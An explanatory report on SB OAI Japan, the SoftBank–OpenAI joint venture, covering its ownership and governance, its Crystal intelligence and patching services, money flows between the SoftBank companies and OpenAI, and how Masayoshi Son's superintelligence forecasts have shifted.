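# SB OAI Japan, the SoftBank–OpenAI joint venture, and Masayoshi Son's forecasts of superintelligence

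## Who owns and runs the joint venture

SB OAI Japan GK is a Tokyo company that sells AI systems to large Japanese businesses and integrates them with clients' own software. OpenAI owns half of it, and two SoftBank companies own the other half. The owners announced the venture in February 2025 and launched it on 5 November 2025. Its main product is a business AI package called Crystal intelligence, and since mid-2026 it has also offered a cybersecurity service with SoftBank Corp.

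"SoftBank" can refer to either of two listed companies. SoftBank Group Corp. is an investment holding company that Masayoshi Son founded and still heads. It owns most of the chip designer Arm and is a large investor in OpenAI. SoftBank Corp. is a Japanese telecom company that SoftBank Group controls, but it has outside shareholders and its own chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa. Most of its revenue now comes from businesses other than telecoms, which brought in 63% of the roughly ¥3.4 trillion it reported for the six months to September 2025 (SoftBank Corp., 2025). OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. It runs its business through OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter.

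The venture mostly sells AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. When SoftBank Group (2025) announced the venture, its examples included generating financial reports and managing customer inquiries. Son's ambitions go far beyond office work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most mental work, a level Son has put at one to ten times human intelligence. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any person, which Son puts at 10,000 times human intelligence. In the risk section of its annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026), SoftBank Group describes itself as investing in the fields essential to bringing about ASI.

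### From the announcement to the launch

The venture was first presented publicly on 3 February 2025, at a Tokyo event for business leaders and the press. Miyakawa opened the event, and the other speakers were Son, Altman and Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm. SoftBank Corp. (2025) quotes Son as saying that the executives present came from companies accounting for about half of Japan's GDP. He did not explain how he reached that figure, but it does show whom he wanted as clients. In conversation with Son, Altman described an agent with as much context and power as an employee, and warned that building one would take a lot of customisation at each company, which is largely what the venture exists to do. Later that day, Son met the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, to report on the plan, according to Japan Today.

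The company was then called SB OpenAI Japan, and its product was called "Cristal intelligence". By November both had their current names. The launch release gives no reason for either change.

The owners had planned to set up the company sooner. At a shareholder meeting in June 2025, Miyakawa said that the target was the end of July and that the company's products were still under discussion, according to Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI Japan AI joint venture is delayed, source says* (2025). SoftBank Corp.'s (2025) summary of his quarterly results presentation on 5 August covered a credit card partnership and a dollar bond issue but did not mention the venture. In mid-September, an unnamed source told Reuters that the plans were significantly behind schedule because preparations were taking longer than anticipated. SoftBank said only that preparations were proceeding.

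That is the only documented explanation, and it is thin. Miyakawa's remark in June suggests that the partners announced the company before they had settled what it would sell. OpenAI's restructuring is another possible cause. The OpenAI party to the February announcement was OpenAI, Inc., but by November it was OpenAI Group PBC, which emerged from the restructuring about a week before the launch. Neither the companies nor Reuters' source connected the two dates.

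Miyakawa announced the launch on 5 November, at the end of a results presentation. The joint venture had no product on the market when it opened. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025) reported that it would start serving outside businesses in 2026 and that SoftBank Corp. would try the technology first.

SB OAI Japan is a different company from OpenAI Japan, OpenAI's own subsidiary, which opened in Tokyo in 2024, before the venture existed. Their work overlaps, however. *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an OpenAI job advertisement for Tokyo, is for engineers to install OpenAI's models directly at its most important customers, which is close to what the venture does. Another OpenAI advertisement for Tokyo is for a manager to look after signed partners in Japan, train their sales staff and flag poor performance early. OpenAI's page *SB OAI Japan GK* presents the venture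 as one such partner, with a website and a profile of its own.

The venture's exclusive rights cover less than OpenAI's whole business in Japan. The English text of the February announcement says the venture will market Crystal intelligence "exclusively to major companies in Japan", which could just mean that it will have no other customers. The Japanese text, SoftBank Group's *OpenAIおよびソフトバンクグループが提携し、企業用最先端AIを開発・販売することに合意* (2025), says more clearly that the venture will be the sole seller of Crystal intelligence to those companies. Neither version stops OpenAI from selling ChatGPT or its models in Japan by other routes.

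### The ownership chain

OpenAI owns 50% of SB OAI Japan, and a holding company called C Holdings Corporation owns the other 50%, according to the launch release (SoftBank Group, 2025). SoftBank Corp. owns 51% of C Holdings and SoftBank Group owns 49%, which gives them indirect stakes in the venture of 25.5% and 24.5%, respectively.

SoftBank Group also has an indirect stake in the joint venture through SoftBank Corp., the telecom company that holds 25.5%. SoftBank's *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, etc.* (2026), filed on 29 June, lists SoftBank Group as holding 40.06% of SoftBank Corp.'s votes through a wholly owned subsidiary. Applying that percentage to the 25.5% gives an indirect stake of 10.2%, which, added to SoftBank Group's own 24.5%, makes its total share 34.7%.

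| Who ultimately holds the share | Working | Share of SB OAI Japan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | direct | 50.0% |
| SoftBank Group, through C Holdings | 50% × 49% | 24.5% |
| SoftBank Group, through SoftBank Corp. | 50% × 51% × 40.06% | 10.2% |
| Other shareholders of SoftBank Corp. | 50% × 51% × 59.94% | 15.3% |

This calculation treats votes as shares of profit, which is close enough here. It leaves out SoftBank Group's minority stake in OpenAI, which gives the group a further share of OpenAI's half. Son held 32.73% of SoftBank Group on 31 March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Ownership* (2026), so his portion of the group's 34.7% comes to about 11.4% of the venture.

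Control passes down the ownership chain without shrinking as the economic share does. SoftBank Corp.'s indirect economic share of the venture is only a quarter, but it holds a majority of C Holdings and so ordinarily decides how C Holdings uses its half of the venture. SoftBank Group counts as SoftBank Corp.'s parent with 40.06% of the votes.

The plan from the start was also for SoftBank Corp. to consolidate the venture as a subsidiary, adding all of the venture's revenue and costs to SoftBank Corp.'s own accounts. This is unusual because the SoftBank side owns exactly half of the venture. The international accounting rules that both SoftBank companies follow allow consolidation only where the parent has control, and half the votes do not normally give control without some extra right, such as the power to appoint most of the managers.

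SoftBank Group has half-owned companies that are subsidiaries and others that are jointly controlled. Its annual report lists A Holdings, the 50% holding company above the internet business LY Corporation, as a subsidiary, and SB Tempus, a medical data company in which it also has 50%, as a jointly controlled company. SB OAI Japan is in neither list, though the lists cover only the main companies. The best sign that the February plan went through is a small detail in a June 2026 release, in which SoftBank Corp. (2026) counted SB OAI Japan as part of the SoftBank Group, next to the two parent companies. If the venture is indeed a consolidated subsidiary, "50–50" describes the split of capital more accurately than the split of control.

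The outside shareholders of SoftBank Corp., with their 15.3%, have an interest in how their company deals with its parent inside C Holdings. SoftBank Corp.'s independent external directors meet to review certain transactions with the parent in advance. According to its filing, SoftBank Corp. held no such meeting in the year to March 2026, when the venture launched, and had no significant transactions with SoftBank Group to disclose. The company may still have followed its procedure, since the agreement to form the venture dates from the previous fiscal year and the directors meet only over transactions that SoftBank Corp. judges to need their review. But outsiders cannot learn from the filing how parent and subsidiary arrived at 49% and 51%.

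### How a godo kaisha works

GK stands for *godo kaisha*, a form of limited liability company modeled on the American LLC and introduced by Japan's Companies Act in 2006. Its owners, legally called members, risk only what they invest and may run the business themselves. A godo kaisha does not need a board of directors, an annual shareholders' meeting or a statutory auditor, and unlike a Japanese stock company, it does not have to publish a yearly balance sheet. The members set almost all of its governance rules in the articles of association.

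The Act's default rules apply where the articles don't provide otherwise. Under these rules, a majority of members decides business matters, regardless of how much capital each contributed. The launch release names only two owners, C Holdings and OpenAI, so each could block the other, even if the capital were split 70–30 instead of equally. Either could handle routine business alone unless the other objected, but amending the articles would require both to consent.

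The Act provides no way to break a deadlock between owners. As a last resort, a member can ask a court to dissolve the company if it can show an unavoidable reason. Joint venture partners normally use contracts to avoid reaching that point. They give one side the final decision on some questions, refer disputes to the two chief executives, or agree in advance on terms for buying each other out. The releases disclose neither SB OAI Japan's articles nor any agreement between its owners, so it is not known which of these methods they chose. SoftBank Corp.'s plan to consolidate the company suggests that the terms somewhat favour SoftBank Corp. OpenAI has a different kind of influence because the venture's products run on its models.

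Both members of this godo kaisha are companies. When a company manages a godo kaisha, the Act requires it to appoint an individual, the executive manager (*shokumu shikkosha*), to do the work. This role is the closest to that of an ordinary chief executive. The joint releases on the venture between February 2025 and July 2026 do not include the executive manager's name or specify which member represents the venture. The name should be in Japan's commercial register, and anyone can buy an extract.

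In their releases, the owners have given the company's name, legal form, launch date, ownership and address, but not its capital or the size of its staff. The address is 1-7-1 Kaigan in Minato ward, the building where both SoftBank companies have their headquarters.

### The people around it

The best-known people associated with SB OAI Japan have authority over it through their positions at its parent companies. None of them has an announced position in the joint venture itself.

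Miyakawa is the closest to the venture's daily business. He is president and chief executive of SoftBank Corp., which holds the majority of C Holdings and supplies the staff. He gave shareholders the July target and later announced the launch. He has been measured about the venture and treats OpenAI as one of several sources of technology. In March 2025, after what SoftBank Corp. (2025) called numerous requests to clarify its stance on AI, he listed the venture alongside the company's own Japanese-language models and an alliance with Microsoft Japan. On launch day he called the venture "one of our promising seeds for growth".

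Son's formal link to the venture is less direct and weaker. He is SoftBank Group's chairman, chief executive and largest shareholder, and a director of SoftBank Corp. with the title of founder. The telecom company's board has thirteen members, including Son and seven independent external directors. In public, however, he acts as the venture's chief salesman. He announced it in February 2025. On 16 June 2026 he opened another Tokyo event, attended by about 200 clients from 150 companies, and presented the cybersecurity service. Miyakawa followed with the results of tests on SoftBank Corp.'s own systems (SoftBank Corp., 2026), and Altman sent a video message. The presentations fairly reflected Son's role as the venture's promoter and Miyakawa's responsibility for making it work.

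Altman runs OpenAI, which owns the other half of the venture. His documented involvement consists of the February 2025 appearance, the video and supportive statements in the releases, none of which gives him a management role. Haas, who runs Arm, is even less involved. Arm took part in the February announcement as a user of the product and a supplier of chip designs, and it owns no share.

Colin Jarvis is the OpenAI executive whose work relates most directly to the venture. He is OpenAI's global head of forward deployed engineering, which means placing engineers inside a customer's organisation to build and run AI systems there. In SoftBank's February 2026 release, *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"*, Jarvis described OpenAI and SoftBank as working "side-by-side" to rebuild business processes and turn the results into templates for the Japanese market. SB OAI Japan uses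 the same method with its own customers. However, Jarvis holds his title at OpenAI, and nothing in the release indicates that he is in charge of the venture's engineers.

Most of those engineers probably come from SoftBank Corp. Under the February 2025 agreement, OpenAI contributes research, technology and engineering support, and SoftBank Corp. seconds sales staff and engineers. Seconded staff in Japan usually keep their contract with the home company, so SoftBank Corp. would still employ much of the workforce. The Japanese text of the agreement says only that SoftBank Corp. will assign people.

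When the venture was announced, Taipei Times (2025) reported that it would take 1,000 people from SoftBank. In July 2026, SoftBank Corp. (2026) said that it and SB OAI Japan would put about 1,000 people on the cybersecurity service. The second figure is the size of a joint team for that service, working alongside a new cyber defence office inside SoftBank Corp., not the venture's headcount.

SoftBank has less influence over OpenAI than the size of its investment might suggest. The board OpenAI had after its October 2025 restructuring included no SoftBank executive. In the risk section of its 2026 annual report, SoftBank Group calls itself a minority shareholder with limited influence over OpenAI's strategy and decisions, and warns investors that OpenAI may put its public mission ahead of shareholder value. SoftBank Group also says there that it sends directors to portfolio companies where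 necessary, but for OpenAI it mentions only monitoring. Owning half of SB OAI Japan therefore gives the SoftBank side a say in how OpenAI's technology reaches Japanese companies, but not in what OpenAI builds.

### How long Son means to stay

Son, then 68, told SoftBank Group's annual shareholders' meeting on 24 June 2026 that he intended to lead the company for another 10 to 15 years. Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reported the remark as part of his case for pursuing his AI plans. Son had also put off leaving in June 2016, when he decided to stay for another five to ten years and Nikesh Arora, the president he had lined up to succeed him, resigned.

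SoftBank Group treats Son's position as a risk to investors because he plays the central role in its management, and if something unforeseen happened to him, it could disrupt the whole group's activities. The company has a contingency plan to keep decisions moving, and its nomination and compensation committee regularly discusses succession, but the passage doesn't name a successor. SoftBank Group also says its main subsidiaries run autonomously under their own chief executives. One of them is SoftBank Corp., which staffs SB OAI Japan and holds the majority of C Holdings. If Son left, the venture would lose someone who has twice filled a room with its customers, but its ownership chain would stay the same.

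## What the venture sells and how money moves between its owners

By August 2026, SB OAI Japan's owners had not announced that Crystal intelligence was on general sale. The cybersecurity service, Patching as a Service, came sixteen months after the venture's announcement but reached full launch before Crystal intelligence.

### How Crystal intelligence changed

In February 2025 the venture's main selling point was fine-tuning, which means training a finished AI model further on a company's own data. SoftBank Group argued that large companies need to do this inside their own IT environments. The venture would give clients a secure place to do it and connect the resulting agents to their systems, aiming eventually to automate all their work. SoftBank Corp., the group's phone company, would go first and planned to automate more than 100 million workflows. The partners didn't define a workflow,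 so outsiders can't check progress towards that number. In a footnote, they ruled out training on confidential or personal information from communications.

By the launch in November 2025, SoftBank Corp. was describing Crystal intelligence more modestly, as a package of OpenAI's latest products sold with installation and integration work tailored to the client. It was still a prototype, which SoftBank Corp. had begun testing on itself, and the only function the company would name was the automatic creation of workflows, according to its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025). The company planned to take on clients one by one because each would need so many people, and it expected the revenue to come from consulting on deployment and related services.

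The third version appeared on 6 February 2026, a day after OpenAI announced Frontier, its platform for building and managing a company's AI agents. SoftBank Corp.'s *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026) describes Crystal intelligence as Frontier plus the people needed to make it work. SoftBank Corp. argues that most companies use AI only for isolated tasks because they worry about security and find it hard to connect AI to their data and older systems. Frontier provides the connections. The venture adds forward deployed engineers, who work inside the client's organisation, and plans to offer groups of agents that it designs for different business processes.

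The description no longer mentioned training on the client's data. It instead emphasised integration, in which an agent looks up the client's records while it works and OpenAI's model can stay unchanged. The companies haven't explained the change, but it makes practical sense because a client with a fine-tuned model has to repeat the training when OpenAI replaces that model, and switching a connected agent to the new one takes less work. The change also makes the product less distinctive, since what the venture adds to OpenAI's platform is now largely labour and knowledge of how Japanese companies' systems fit together.

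### From choosing the tasks to daily use

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to prepare its monthly financial reports. This example follows the stages SoftBank Corp. listed in February 2026, but the details are illustrative. The engineers first work out with the accounting staff how the report is made now, which steps an agent could take over and which should stay with people. They then connect the agent to the accounting system, the sales database and any other systems that hold the figures. This can be the slow part, because large companies often run old, heavily customised software.

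The manufacturer then sets security and governance rules, which specify the records the agent may read, what it may do alone and who must approve the rest. An agent that only drafts a report needs fairly light limits, but one that can also correct ledger entries needs tighter limits and a log of everything it does. After that the agent goes into daily use, and the engineers stay on to fix errors and get the staff to rely on it. If the agent works, the venture can adapt the design for the next manufacturer, which should make later projects cheaper.

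### Whether Crystal intelligence is on sale

On 6 February 2026, SoftBank Corp. was still testing Frontier internally and aimed to roll out Crystal intelligence within the year. Within a week, SoftBank Group's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, told a press conference that a service to help Japanese companies introduce AI would start that month in partnership with OpenAI (Adnkronos, 2026). He may have meant early work with a few chosen clients, because three months later SoftBank Corp. still described the launch as upcoming.

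SoftBank Corp. had also loosened its target by then. In its *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for FY2025* (2026), it said it planned to launch its new AI services, including Crystal intelligence, one after another "from FY2026", which runs to March 2027. It expected them to contribute fully to earnings only from the following year, and it had counted on Crystal intelligence "relatively conservatively" in its plan to 2030. The *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026), from August, covers the cybersecurity service but not Crystal intelligence. None of these documents names an outside customer, and the only user SoftBank Corp. has identified is itself.

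### Patching as a Service

A patch is software that fixes a flaw in another program. Son presented Patching as a Service in June 2026 as a defence against attackers who use AI. SB OAI Japan supplies OpenAI's technology for the service, and SoftBank Corp. supplies the operating experience.

The AI first checks the client's source code for anomalous code, configuration mistakes and outdated ways of checking a user's identity. Where necessary, the service then tests whether someone could exploit a flaw in the running system. Next, it simulates an attack based on what an attacker could observe from outside, which can expose weaknesses that are hard to find in the code. The client then receives a report that ranks the problems by urgency and recommends repairs, and specialists are available to advise. Finally, the service writes the patches, tests them in a simulated version of the system and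 installs them.

That last stage was new in July. When SoftBank announced the service in June, it promised assessments, planning and advice, which left the repairs to the client. Installing patches is more useful but riskier, since a bad patch can take down the client's system.

SoftBank Corp. tried the technology on its own systems first. In June, it reported that it had assessed about 700 of its roughly 1,800 systems, the ones whose source code it manages internally. It found 10,500 vulnerabilities, an average of 15 per system, and judged about 4,000 of them serious enough to need prompt repair. The assessment left out the other 1,100 systems, and clients will have the same gap wherever they run software whose code they don't hold.

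According to SoftBank Corp., assessments at a "select group" of early customers found an average of about 280 potential vulnerabilities per 10 million lines of code, of which about 70 (25%) were high-risk. This rate can't be compared with the 10,500 figure for SoftBank Corp.'s own systems, because the company didn't say how many lines of code those systems contain.

Some of these potential flaws may be harmless, since automated code checks often raise false alarms, and SoftBank Corp. gives no false alarm rate for either set of results. It says it repaired its own systems within a short time, but not how many of the 4,000 urgent flaws it fixed. It also doesn't disclose the number of early customers, prices or revenue. At the June event, SoftBank announced no monetary value for the service and offered everyone present a free diagnosis, according to ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank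 rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026). Some of the first assessments may therefore have brought in no revenue.

Three early customers, all unnamed, commented in the July release. A trading company said it received its report two days after the assessment began, on a system whose checks normally take about two months each year. A healthcare-related company said other providers had always taken at least two to three weeks to deliver a report. The seller chose these testimonials, and they are better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The third comment, from a retailer, is more informative because it specifies the flaws, which were weak boundaries between users' permissions on a shared system and login credentials that were not properly separated.

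The target of 3,000 is the number of eligible companies, and SoftBank Corp. hasn't disclosed how many have signed up. If all of them did, the team of about 1,000 would have one person for every three clients, so the AI would have to do most of the work. In November 2025, SoftBank Corp. hoped to build a sales organisation of about that size within a year, depending on how the venture's business grew. By August 2026, it had 1,000 people working on cybersecurity instead (SoftBank Corp., 2026). The company also plans a separate service to rewrite clients' old code in newer languages and move it to the cloud, which is a bigger job than patching and possibly a better business.

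### The $3 billion pledge

In February 2025, SoftBank Group promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies. There appears to be no public figure for what it has actually spent. When an analyst asked for one on a call in November 2025, Goto replied that payments would follow the group companies' usage and that SoftBank Group itself would pay that year, but he gave no amount (SoftBank Group, *FY25Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2025). If payments do follow usage, the $3 billion is closer to a target than to a fixed bill.

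The $3 billion target is ambitious. At the exchange rate SoftBank Group used in February 2026, it equals about ¥467 billion, nearly twice the ¥255.8 billion that SoftBank Corp.'s whole cloud and AI business took in during the year to March 2026.

SoftBank Corp. has protected itself from most of the risk. It pays SoftBank Group only for what it uses, and in SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025), its finance executives said that the cost of Crystal intelligence would depend on the results it achieved and that they expected no harm to profits. This benefits the telecom company's outside shareholders, but OpenAI may want payment whether or not an agent saves a SoftBank department any money. SoftBank Group would presumably have to cover any shortfall.

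SoftBank Corp. also projected that SB OAI Japan would make no loss from its first fiscal year onward. Because the venture had nothing yet to sell to outsiders, it could break even by March 2026 only if it had income from inside the group or very low costs.

In May 2026, SoftBank Corp.'s finance team listed SB OAI Japan among the company's subsidiaries with large outside owners, which confirms that SoftBank Corp. consolidates the venture. When the venture makes a profit, SoftBank Corp.'s operating income will therefore include all of the venture's operating profit, but only about a quarter of the venture's after-tax profit will belong to SoftBank Corp.'s shareholders.

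### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and the loan

SoftBank Group has put far more money into OpenAI's shares than into its products. It had invested $34.6 billion by February 2026, when it agreed to add $30 billion in three equal payments, due in April, July and October. The additional $30 billion equals ten years of its pledged spending on OpenAI's products. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company.

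The group holds the shares through SoftBank Vision Fund 2, an investment fund it finances. To pay for them, it sold its shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, among other assets, and planned to use bridge loans, short-term loans that a borrower later replaces with longer-term financing. It paid the last $10 billion on 1 October with money raised from foreign-currency bonds, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

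Every quarter SoftBank Group estimates the value of its OpenAI stake and records the change as profit or loss, even though it hasn't sold anything. By the end of September 2026, it had invested $54.6 billion and valued the stake at $99.6 billion, a gain of $45 billion. In the year to March 2026, OpenAI accounted for ¥6,730.4 billion of the group's ¥7,286.5 billion investment profit, or 92%, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group's FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026).

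SoftBank Group has also used the stake to borrow, taking out a $10 billion loan in August 2026. Singh (2026) explains in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that the formal collateral is the borrower's cash account and that the lenders have no direct claim on the OpenAI shares, although EconoTimes describes the loan as secured against them. If the shares fall significantly in value, the borrower may still have to put up more cash or repay the loan. SoftBank would then need cash just as its largest AI investment was losing value, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

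### Investor, customer and reseller

OpenAI also pays, or will pay, SoftBank companies. Singh points to long leases on SoftBank-backed data centres in Texas and Ohio. In Ohio, SB Energy, the group's American energy and data centre developer, plans to build and run an eight-gigawatt complex and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI is also a customer of Arm. In SoftBank Group's *Q4 FY25 Investor Briefing Q&A* (2026), Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, named OpenAI and Meta as the main sources of an extra $1 billion in demand for a new Arm processor.

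| Who pays | Who receives | What for | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Group | OpenAI | Shares | $64.6 billion in total |
| SoftBank Group | OpenAI | AI products for group companies | $3 billion a year pledged, actual spending unknown |
| SoftBank Corp. | SoftBank Group | Its own use of Crystal intelligence | None |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Lease of the Ohio data centre | None |
| OpenAI | Arm | Processors | None for OpenAI alone |

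Critics worry that these payments sustain each other. SoftBank's money helps OpenAI grow and commit to data centres and chips, which brings business to SoftBank companies. A higher price for OpenAI's shares also raises SoftBank's profits and makes it easier for SoftBank to borrow and invest again. Singh argues that the links work in both directions, so trouble at OpenAI would hurt several parts of SoftBank at once.

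Atul Goyal, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, has made the complaint most sharply. He estimated that about $60 billion of the $70 billion in cash OpenAI had raised over 12 months came from SoftBank, and called the result a "self-reinforcing valuation loop", as quoted in the Financial Times' *SoftBank profits surge on $25bn gain for OpenAI stake*. His estimate looks too high. According to SoftBank Group's schedule, it had paid in $44.6 billion in total when that article appeared in May 2026, so he probably included money it had promised but not yet paid. SoftBank also didn't set the latest price alone, since its $30 billion was about a quarter of a funding round of up to $122 billion. Even with both corrections, concentration is still a concern, because a company that gets 92% of its investment profit from one investment is exposed to a fall in that investment's value, however fair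 the price was.

SB OAI Japan is a small part of this arrangement, and could make it less circular by bringing in outside money if, for example, a Japanese bank or railway pays for Crystal intelligence. But no outside customer for Crystal intelligence has been named, so the known demand for the venture's main product still comes from SoftBank companies. Their spending adds to OpenAI's revenue, which helps support the value of SoftBank's shares.

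On the November 2025 call, an analyst asked Goto about circular investing among OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle, and his reply didn't really address it. He agreed that AI valuations had risen over two years, but said SoftBank would invest if it judged them fair and that a company's strategic importance mattered more than whether it looked expensive. SoftBank Group's financial limits are a better answer. It aims to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to repay two years of maturing bonds. The cash rule offers real protection, but the debt limit offers less because OpenAI is a large part of the holdings, and a fall in its value would raise the ratio without any new borrowing.

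### The loss and the share price in November 2026

SoftBank Group reported a net loss of ¥768 billion for April to September 2026, after a profit of ¥2,924 billion in the same months of 2025. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, linked the result to worries about AI investments. *(Update) SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept* (Jiji Press, 2026) points to a more specific cause, a ¥597.2 billion loss from revising plans to buy power generation equipment for the group's American data centres. SoftBank's investments still earned ¥1,725.7 billion, although that was over ¥2 trillion less than a year before.

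A collapse in OpenAI's value therefore didn't cause the loss, but OpenAI matters to it in two less direct ways. The huge gains of 2025, which had covered weak results elsewhere, did not recur on the same scale, and OpenAI is the intended tenant of data centres that SoftBank is building. By March 2026, SoftBank Group had already paid ¥678.7 billion in advance for American power and AI infrastructure, and Goto expected to move that cost into separate project financing. The later loss may involve some of the same equipment, but the company explained it too briefly to be sure.

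SoftBank Group's shares had lost about a third of their value over the year, but they rose nearly 14% on 10 November, before that day's results. On 20 November they fell by as much as 16.58% as technology shares dropped across Asia, following a 2.3% fall in America's Nasdaq index. Japan's Nikkei 225 lost up to 4.85% and South Korea's Kospi 4.5%. A strong first day of trading for OpenAI's rival Anthropic had failed to lift the sector.

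SoftBank's shares fell more than three times as much as the Nikkei that day. They fell further because SoftBank is much more exposed to AI than the average Japanese company, through OpenAI, Arm and its data centres, and borrowed money adds to that exposure. EconoTimes reported no bad news about OpenAI's business that day.

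## Son's forecasts of superintelligence and how they have changed

In February 2017 Masayoshi Son expected computers to pass human intelligence by about 2047. In June 2026 he expected superintelligence by about 2028. The two dates aren't directly comparable because he also changed what he was forecasting. Each implied year below is the date he spoke plus the interval he gave.

| Date and occasion | Forecast | Implied year |
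|---|---|---|
| February 2017, trade show in Barcelona | Computers surpass human intelligence within 30 years, and one chip has an IQ of 10,000 | 2047 |
| October 2023, SoftBank conference in Tokyo | AGI within 10 years, at ten times all human intelligence combined | 2033 |
| October 2023, same speech | ASI in 20 years, at 10,000 times human intelligence | 2043 |
| June 2024, shareholder meeting | AGI in three to five years, at one to ten times human intelligence | 2027–2029 |
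| June 2024, same meeting | ASI in ten years, at 10,000 times | 2034 |
| October 2024, conference in Riyadh | ASI by 2035, at 10,000 times | 2035 |
| February 2025, announcement of SB OAI Japan | AGI "much sooner" than two years | Before February 2027 |
| June 2025, shareholder meeting | SoftBank leads the ASI industry within ten years | 2035 |
| December 2025, meeting in Seoul | AI surpasses people as people surpass goldfish | None reported |
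| June 2026, CNBC interview | Superintelligence within two years | 2028 |

### From 2047 to 2028

Son had already made the 2017 forecast at an Arm conference in 2016, the year SoftBank bought the chip designer, according to Futurism. He first changed his dates in October 2023, when he predicted AGI within ten years and ASI within 20, according to CNN (2023). Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, reported that in the same speech he gave an earlier date, 2030, for AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity. Son said he thought he was the only person who expected AGI within a decade, but Taylor's article also cites Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025.

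Eight months later, Son halved his estimate of the time until ASI. He told the June 2024 shareholder meeting that ASI would take a decade and AGI three to five years, Quartz reported. AI News (2024) gave the dates as 2035 for ASI and 2030 for AGI. In a letter to shareholders dated the same day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), he said only that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. In Riyadh that October, he repeated the 2035 date for ASI, according to The Star's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024).

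Son made his boldest forecast about AGI while promoting SB OAI Japan. At the venture's announcement in February 2025, he said that AGI would arrive in much less than two years and that large Japanese corporations would get it first, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents*. In June 2025, he said he wanted SoftBank to become "the organizer of the industry" for ASI within ten years, as quoted in Tomás's *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era*. This business goal did not specify when ASI itself would arrive.

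In the June 2026 CNBC interview, according to Quartz, Son said superintelligence would come in the next two years. He added that he had deliberately been conservative in his earlier forecast of ten years, and had privately expected four. Four years from June 2024 and two years from June 2026 both end in 2028. So by his own account his real forecast had not changed, even though he presented recent news from OpenAI as a reason to expect superintelligence sooner.

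His explanation also casts doubt on what he told shareholders. In his 2024 letter, Son introduced the ten-year estimate with the words "my view is". Either he gave shareholders a date he did not believe, or he now misremembers what he believed. There appears to be no public record of the four-year figure from before 2026, so if superintelligence arrives in 2028, he deserves credit only for the forecast he made in June 2026.

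Son was vaguer in his letter of 24 June 2026, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*. He set "bringing ASI to life" as the challenge for his seventies, which run from 2027 to 2037, but did not say in which year ASI would arrive or how many times more intelligent than humans it would be. His timeline is consistent with ASI arriving in 2028 or as late as 2037.

### What "10,000 times smarter" measures

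Son has used the number 10,000 in his speeches since 2017, but its meaning has changed. He first expected a single computer chip to reach the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 (The Japan Times, 2017), compared with a human average of 100 (Total Telecom, 2017). That is 100 times the average, although Fortune printed 1,000 times. By October 2023, he was using 10,000 as the multiple of human intelligence.

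Neither version has a usable unit. An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average. Even a score of 200 is so rare that there are not enough people in the world to calibrate it. As for the multiple, no agreed scale defines what it means for one mind to be twice as intelligent as another. An AI system could work 10,000 times faster than a person, run as 10,000 copies or make a ten-thousandth as many mistakes. Pocket calculators already meet the speed measure for arithmetic. All three can be measured, but Son has not chosen one.

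Son has also changed the baseline he uses to define AGI. In 2023 he said it would have ten times the intelligence of all humanity combined. In June 2024 he said it would have one to ten times that of a single human, and his letter said it would only match a human genius. Taken literally, this reduced the intelligence required for AGI by a factor of billions in eight months, since there are about eight billion people. His AGI date moved from 2033 to 2027–2029 over the same period, but this change is much less striking given the easier target.

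Son came closest to explaining the figure in Seoul in December 2025, when he said that 10,000 times was the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's, as quoted in RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. If he meant the number of neurons, the ratio is about right for a small fish. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and an adult zebrafish's has around ten million. But neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

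Son's 2024 letter contains one testable claim, that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of their present level. If deaths fell in proportion, the roughly 1.2 million people killed on the world's roads each year would drop to about 120. That result would depend as much on how widely people adopted safer vehicles as on how intelligent the AI was. His 2026 letter makes the forecast harder to test, because Son now wants ASI to mean intelligence "guided by wisdom", not cognitive ability alone, and he offers no test for wisdom.

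Son used the word superintelligence in both 2017 and 2026, and both times he expected AI to improve itself. Sabin's *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity* reported that expectation as part of the 2017 forecast, which was for 2047. But the 2017 forecast was about a chip cheap enough to put in a shoe, while the 2026 forecast was about the most advanced models, which run in enormous data centres. AI in a data centre could surpass human intelligence decades before a chip in a shoe does, so both dates could turn out to be right.

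### Whether AI is designing its own successors

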